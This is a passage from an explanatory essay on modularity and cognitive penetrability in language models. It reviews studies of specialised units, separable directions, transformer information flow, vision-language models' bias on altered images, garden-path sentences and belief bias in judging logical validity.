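| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
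| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. In the one model where the researchers repeated the ablations with the longest lists, accuracy fell by 43 points within domains and by almost 17 between them. Hanna's figures of 15 and 11 per cent also give a ratio of about 1.4. The match may be a coincidence, since the studies counted different things in different models, but both sets of results would make sense if each domain had a few specialised units and relied on many others shared with other domains.

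### Separate directions in shared units

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network can keep two jobs separate even if every unit takes part in both. Suppose later layers get information about grammar from the sum of two units' activities and about meaning from the difference. If the activities are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Switching off the first unit leaves 0 and 1, which changes both the sum and the difference. But changing the activities to 1 and −1 makes the sum zero and leaves the difference at 2. This removes the information about grammar but keeps the information about meaning. The two jobs use separate directions, or combinations of activity, in the same units.

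The researchers search for such directions with three increasingly flexible methods. The first only sorts units into groups. The second can also rotate the axes, for example by replacing two units' activities with their sum and difference. The third allows axes that are not at right angles.

They tried these methods on small networks of 256 units that received evidence about both motion and colour and had to report one or the other. The networks were right about 87 per cent of the time. Neither sorting units nor rotating the axes separated the two jobs, but the third method did:

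| Directions removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so removing the motion directions left almost no ability to judge motion.

A method this flexible might find divisions that aren't there. To check for this, Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers before searching, and the separation almost disappeared. As expected, their method also did not separate tasks that rely on the same computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them.

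They then looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in three language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They used paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different words. In the largest model, sorting units did not separate grammar from meaning. With the most flexible method, the directions for meaning picked out the sentence with matching grammar only about 5 per cent as often as the directions for grammar did.

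This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately, because the researchers did not remove either set of directions and measure the effect on the model's language. That test matters because in their motion networks, a single direction tracked the strength of the motion well, yet removing it lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The language experiment also separated grammar from word meaning, both of which the brain's language network handles, and did not compare language with reasoning.

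The method changes how to read negative results. When researchers find no specialised units, as in Jamaa and colleagues' study, the model's computations may still be separate. Chemla and Nefdt imagined two networks made of different units, but two networks could also share the same units.

### Separation by design

Some language models are designed with separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several groups of units called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them to process each token. The main purpose is to save computation, since the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Engineers do not normally assign particular kinds of input to each expert, so the router learns during training where to send each token.

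Training need not divide the experts by subject, despite their name. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI reported that their model Mixtral sent biology papers and philosophy papers to much the same experts. The patterns they found had more to do with form. For example, the spaces that indent code tended to go to the same experts. A built-in switch therefore doesn't guarantee a separate part for language, and Han and colleagues found specialised units in models without such a switch.

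Building a network out of parts can even make the parts more versatile. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, reviewed networks that use copies of one small network in many positions. Because the same weights have to work in every position, the small network tends to become a flexible problem solver rather than a specialist.

Engineers can also choose the specialisations themselves. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model's experts to divide the work roughly as brain networks do. Han and colleagues report that this preserved the model's ability to reason and made it easier to interpret and steer. The result shows that a model can work well with a brain-like division, but not that it would develop one without being trained to.

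### Why would a network divide itself?

Specialisation in the brain might be a way of saving energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less if most neurons are inactive during any one task. Saving energy cannot explain specialised units in language models, because nothing in their training penalises a unit for being active.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference, which could occur while a model is running or while it is being trained. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, guess at a motive and work out the path of a bullet. If the same units did all this at once, the signals could get mixed up. In training, suppose grammar would work best if a certain weight were 0.8, and arithmetic if it were 0.2. Training on both might leave the weight near 0.5, which suits neither. If grammar and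 arithmetic used separate units, training could set the weights for each independently.

This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since the researchers examined finished models and did not vary the amount of interference. Some of Saha's results also count against a simple version of the idea. If separate directions can keep signals apart within shared units, separate units are not necessary for that purpose.

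Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks using two rules for how a unit converts its input into activity. For one pair of unrelated tasks, 74 per cent of units specialised in one or the other under the first rule, compared with 30 per cent under the second. Both kinds of network were more than 95 per cent accurate on every task. Whether specialisation appears in single units therefore depends on a network's design as well as the tasks it learns.

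Han and colleagues compare the similarity between brains and models to that between the wings of birds and bats, which evolved independently. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are not independent of human brains in the same way. Models might develop separate units partly because human writing already keeps subjects apart, as when a mathematics textbook contains little about people's feelings. Researchers could test this by training a network on texts that mix subjects in every paragraph.

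### Specialised but not closed

Fodor considered encapsulation the most important feature of a module, but specialised units need not be encapsulated. The ablations show which units matter for an answer, but not what information those units can use. In most transformers, each component receives the combined output of all the earlier ones, so a language unit in a late layer could use the results of reasoning in a middle layer. Han and colleagues found the important units for all four domains mostly in the same middle and late layers, although some language units were in early layers.

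Removing reasoning units had almost no effect on the language tasks, but a model could answer most of them using grammar alone. For example, "the keys on the table" needs a plural verb, and choosing one requires no knowledge about keys. Such tasks cannot test whether a model uses knowledge of the world when grammar allows more than one possibility.

The results are more informative about where specialised systems come from. A transformer has no language units before training, and the same procedure adjusts its weights whatever the text is about. Yet the trained models had units that mattered a great deal for grammatical agreement and hardly at all for arithmetic. A domain-general learner can therefore produce a system that is at least partly domain-specific, as seems to happen when people learn to read. Someone who examined only the trained model might wrongly conclude that its language units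 were built in. The same mistake is possible with the brain's language network, although the models do not show how children learn.

A learner may also become less general as it learns. Once certain units specialise in agreement, further examples of agreement may mostly change the weights of those units, so that the model learns new grammar and new arithmetic by changing partly different weights. Researchers could look for this by repeating Han's measurements at intervals during training. If units that first served many tasks came to serve only one, the model would be developing much as Karmiloff-Smith proposed infants do.

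## Can a network's knowledge change how it processes its input?

By Pylyshyn's criterion, a process is penetrable if changing a belief alters it directly and in a way that the content of the belief explains. We can apply this criterion to a network if it has information about the world that could function as a belief, whether or not networks believe anything.

### What could count as a belief

A language model has information of this kind in its weights, in its prompt and in the conclusions it reaches along the way. Its weights store facts from training, for example that dogs have four legs. Its prompt may state that there are two apples on a table. If the prompt instead states that there were three apples and Ruth ate two, the network may work out that one is left.

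Information counts as evidence against a closed language system only if it comes from outside that system. The fact that the subject of "examine" is normally alive doesn't qualify, because it could be part of a vocabulary. The fact that Dutch trains are yellow does, because it could not. A statement in a prompt about the number of apples on a particular table also qualifies. Although its words are the language system's own input, the number of apples isn't a fact about English.

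Conclusions are the clearest case of knowledge that may come from outside the early language system. Han and colleagues found language units but not reasoning units in early layers, and suggest that these layers analyse the language and that later reasoning uses the result. If so, a conclusion about apples would form outside the early language system, after that system had analysed the input.

### Which way information can flow

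The design of a standard transformer limits what each layer can use. A layer receives the activity that the layer below passes up, at the current word and at earlier words. (Strictly, these are tokens.) If *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activity in layer *l* at word number *t*, then

*h*(*l*, *t*) = *F*ₗ(*h*(*l* − 1, 1), …, *h*(*l* − 1, *t*)),

where *F*ₗ is the calculation that layer *l* performs with its weights. Each term on the right has a formula of the same kind, one layer down. Substituting these all the way to the bottom leaves only the words up to *t* and the weights of layers 1 to *l*. Activity in higher layers doesn't appear anywhere, and neither do later words.

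Suppose a 40-layer network is given the prompt "Ruth put three apples on the table and ate two. Put the apple on the towel in the box." Suppose also that layer 5 is the first to analyse "on the towel" as a destination or a description, and that layer 30 is the first to compute, at the word "two", that one apple is left.

When the network gets to "towel", layer 30 has already computed the result of the subtraction. But layer 5 can't use that result, because it receives only what layer 4 computed at "towel" and at the words before it. Layer 4's activity at "two" may include both numbers, but not their difference. Layer 31 can use the result at "towel", and may override the analysis that came from layer 5.

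The conclusion can reach layer 5 only as text. If the user had first asked how many apples were left, and the network had written "One", that word would have entered at the bottom layer like any other. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use this route all the time.

| Information | Available to layer 5 at "towel"? |
|---|---|
| An earlier statement that there is one apple | Yes |
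| A fact stored in the weights of layers 1 to 5 | Yes |
| A fact stored in the weights of layer 30 | No |
| A conclusion first formed in layer 30 | Only if the network writes it out and takes it in again |

All this follows from the network's design, not from experiments. We can't infer from it whether a real network analyses grammar in early layers, or in which layer it reaches a given conclusion. It also isn't encapsulation in Fodor's sense, because the barrier depends on the layer and not on the subject. Layer 5 can't use a conclusion reached in a later layer, whether it is about grammar or apples, but it can use a plain statement about apples. Training can also change the early weights, so what a network learns over time may affect its early processing even where a momentary conclusion cannot.

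### Dogs with five legs

The most striking effects of stored knowledge come from models that take images as well as text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used image generators to make pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, such as five-legged dogs and three-legged birds. They also changed about one element in each of a set of logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

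Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17 per cent correct on the full set of altered pictures and related tests, and 2 per cent on questions about the animals' legs. About three quarters of their answers matched what common knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. GPT-5, which came out later, averaged 31 per cent. It got 85 per cent of the chess questions right but 5 per cent of those about legs.

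The tests included the Müller-Lyer illusion and five others. The models were right 78 per cent of the time about the standard versions and 24 per cent about versions that the researchers had redrawn to reverse the correct answer. Most of the models seem to have recognised a famous illusion and given the standard answer. A person who knows that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal still sees one as longer, whereas these models tended to report equal lines even when one was longer.

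More recent models do better but have the same weakness. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and in 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. The majority answer among people who saw each picture for a few seconds was correct for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Models overlooked a missing part more often than an extra one.

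The main test had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show the limits of current systems. But switching reasoning on in four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only about 4 points. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar fall in GPT-5's accuracy, from 78 to 47 per cent, and nearly all the errors were the answers the model would be expected to give from prior knowledge.

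### Failing to see or failing to say

When a model gives a wrong answer about a dog's legs, the error may come from how it processed the picture or from how it chose its answer. The same ambiguity arose with people who judged distances after throwing a heavy ball.

In one common design, a separate network called an image encoder processes the picture first and passes its results to a language model. No information flows back to the encoder, so neither the prompt nor the language model's knowledge can change how it processes the picture, although the encoder may have learned expectations of its own in training.

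Vo and colleagues examined a small model of this type with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a network's activity. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95 per cent of the time using the encoder's output, and 89 per cent of the time using the last layer of the language model. Yet the model answered "4" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected.

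That seems right for this model, with some reservations. A probe can find information that the network cannot use. The model was also poor at telling four plain rectangles from five, where no common knowledge could mislead it, so part of its trouble was counting. The probe's accuracy dropped slightly on the way up through the network for animals but not for rectangles, so knowledge about animals may have slightly weakened the representation as well as determining the answer.

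Telling models that something is unusual gives a more direct test, because it changes a stated belief without changing the picture. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples, one of them an animal with five legs. It still gave the usual number 78 per cent of the time and was right 3 per cent of the time. When they added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, the usual answer fell to 13 per cent, but correct answers rose only to 8 per cent. The hint steered the model away from the usual answer but did little to lead it to the right one, which looks like an effect on judgement.

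With GPT-4.1, the same hint raised accuracy from 24 to 61 per cent. But three quarters of the animals were mammals with five legs, so a model that always guessed "5" after the hint would have scored 75 per cent.

Attention is another possibility, and Pylyshyn did not count its effects as penetration. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two models directed more attention to the parts in question when they answered correctly, by 35 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. The researchers then increased attention to those parts in 14 models. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Poor attention, at least of the kind they could correct, explains little of the gap of over 40 points.

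### Two readings of one sentence

In text, the nearest equivalent to the question about early vision is whether knowledge changes the grammatical structure a network represents. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for such structure in two models, using openings like "After the politician signed the bill". A comma is likely to come next if "the bill" is what the politician signed, but the next word might be "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause.

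They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of the features respond to something recognisable. In the smaller model, which has six layers, the lower layers mostly had features for particular words, and the upper layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Features for both readings were active at once. Strengthening the features for one reading and switching off those for the other reversed the model's preference for the next word, so the features affect processing.

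This is closer to a parser that weighs several structures than to Frazier's, which builds one at a time. But the identified features only partly accounted for the model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't vary how plausible each reading was.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, did vary plausibility. They gave people and models sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man had hunted the deer. Both did worse when the noun was something people commonly hunt than when it was something like a child. However, plausibility also affected answers about "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which doesn't invite the misreading, so much of the effect could come from guessing what probably happened.

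In another task, which tests grammar more directly, they asked models to split each sentence into two. A model that had misread the sentence might write "The man hunted the deer." Nearly all the models were over 90 per cent accurate with the reordered sentences, whether plausible or not. They did worse with the misleading sentences, though better when the misreading was implausible. So plausibility made more difference where the structure was misleading. Even this may reflect only a link between "hunted" and "deer", which often occur together.

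A model's answers are a poor guide to its earlier analysis. When Hanna and Mueller asked the larger of their models follow-up questions, the features that produced its answers overlapped by at most 0.2 per cent with those that had determined how it read the ambiguous words. Changing the earlier features hardly affected the answers.

### What a correction leaves behind

A reader who reaches "ran" can look back at "the deer", but a transformer cannot recompute its activity at "deer", because that activity never depends on later words. It can only build a better analysis at later positions. Whether the old analysis still matters depends on whether later processing uses it.

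Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that after a sentence like the one about the deer, 22 models were more likely to treat "the baby" as the object in a new fragment, "While the nurse washed the baby". With controls for the verb and the missing comma, the odds of this reading roughly doubled on average. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

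Ding then replaced the activity at "the deer" with activity from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is the subject from the start. Across nine models, this removed nearly two thirds of the effect on average, and almost all of it in the two largest. Replacing the activity at "ran into the woods" removed none of it. The discarded reading was still stored where the network had first computed it, and the network used it from there when processing later text.

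Models also continue to be influenced by statements that have been corrected. Ding gave models text such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the odds of continuing with Thursday were between about 2 and 10 times as high as when the first sentence was about a dinner instead. New information evidently influences these models without fully replacing the old. Experiments that compare two beliefs should therefore put each in a separate prompt, rather than state one and then retract it.

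### Believable conclusions

Knowledge has a large effect on whether models judge an argument valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises or conclusion are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided canines exist, although the conclusion is false. People tend to reject such arguments and to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported the same tendency in models.

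Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the following shares of arguments correctly when it had to answer at once:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 61% |
| **Invalid argument** | 68% | 98% |

The truth of the conclusion made a difference of 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones, an average of 35. When the model reasoned in writing first, the average fell to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 to 1. This fits the models' design, since their early layers process the written steps as input. But writing also lets a model do more computation, so the result doesn't show that passing the steps through the early layers is what reduces the effect.

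Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid", and did the same for "false" and "true". The two differences were similar, and adding the one for truth could change a model's judgement of validity. When the researchers added either difference in late layers, it could almost completely control the corresponding kind of judgement, but adding it in early layers had almost no effect.

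They took all these measurements just before the answer, so the result concerns where the model forms its verdict, not how it processed the premises. The result is also compatible with a closed language system, since Fodor assigns judging arguments to the central systems.

### Two trays and a towel

None of these experiments tested whether changing a stated belief affects a network's early analysis of grammar, and there seems to be no direct test of this. The study in which people moved apples suggests how to run one.

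The prompt could describe a red tray and a blue tray. Each has an apple on a towel, an empty towel and a box, and the blue tray also has a second apple on a napkin. Ruth is at one of the trays and hears an instruction that begins "Put the apple on the towel". If her tray has two apples, "on the towel" is more likely to describe which apple to move. Only the colour of Ruth's tray differs between the prompts, and half the stories would put the extra apple on the red tray instead, so associations between words could not explain a consistent difference.

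The simplest test is to measure what the network predicts after "towel". A full stop fits if the towel is a destination, while "in", as in "in the box", fits if it is part of a description. But this prediction, like an answer, is only the network's output, so researchers would also need a probe that distinguishes the two structures. They would train it on unambiguous sentences about other objects and apply it at "towel" in every layer. To check that the network uses what the probe finds, they could swap the activity along the probe's direction between the two prompts, one layer at a time, and see whether the prediction changes.

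In this version the network has to work out how many apples Ruth has. If it first does so in layer 30, the grammar in layer 5 cannot vary with the number, and finding that it doesn't would only confirm the network's design. The informative comparison is with prompts that state the number, such as "Ruth has one apple and two pears" and "Ruth has two apples and one pear", because the design allows layer 5 to use a stated number.

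If the stated number shifted the probe's reading in early layers, and swapping the activity there changed the prediction, a stated belief would have penetrated early grammatical processing. If early layers favoured the destination reading regardless of the number, and only later layers were affected by it, the network would resemble a closed parser with a later check. Early layers might also not distinguish the two structures, which seems possible given the word features that Hanna and Mueller found in the lowest layers of their smaller model. Then there would be no early choice of structure for a belief to influence, and researchers would have to look for penetration in later layers, where conclusions about the apples may already be available.
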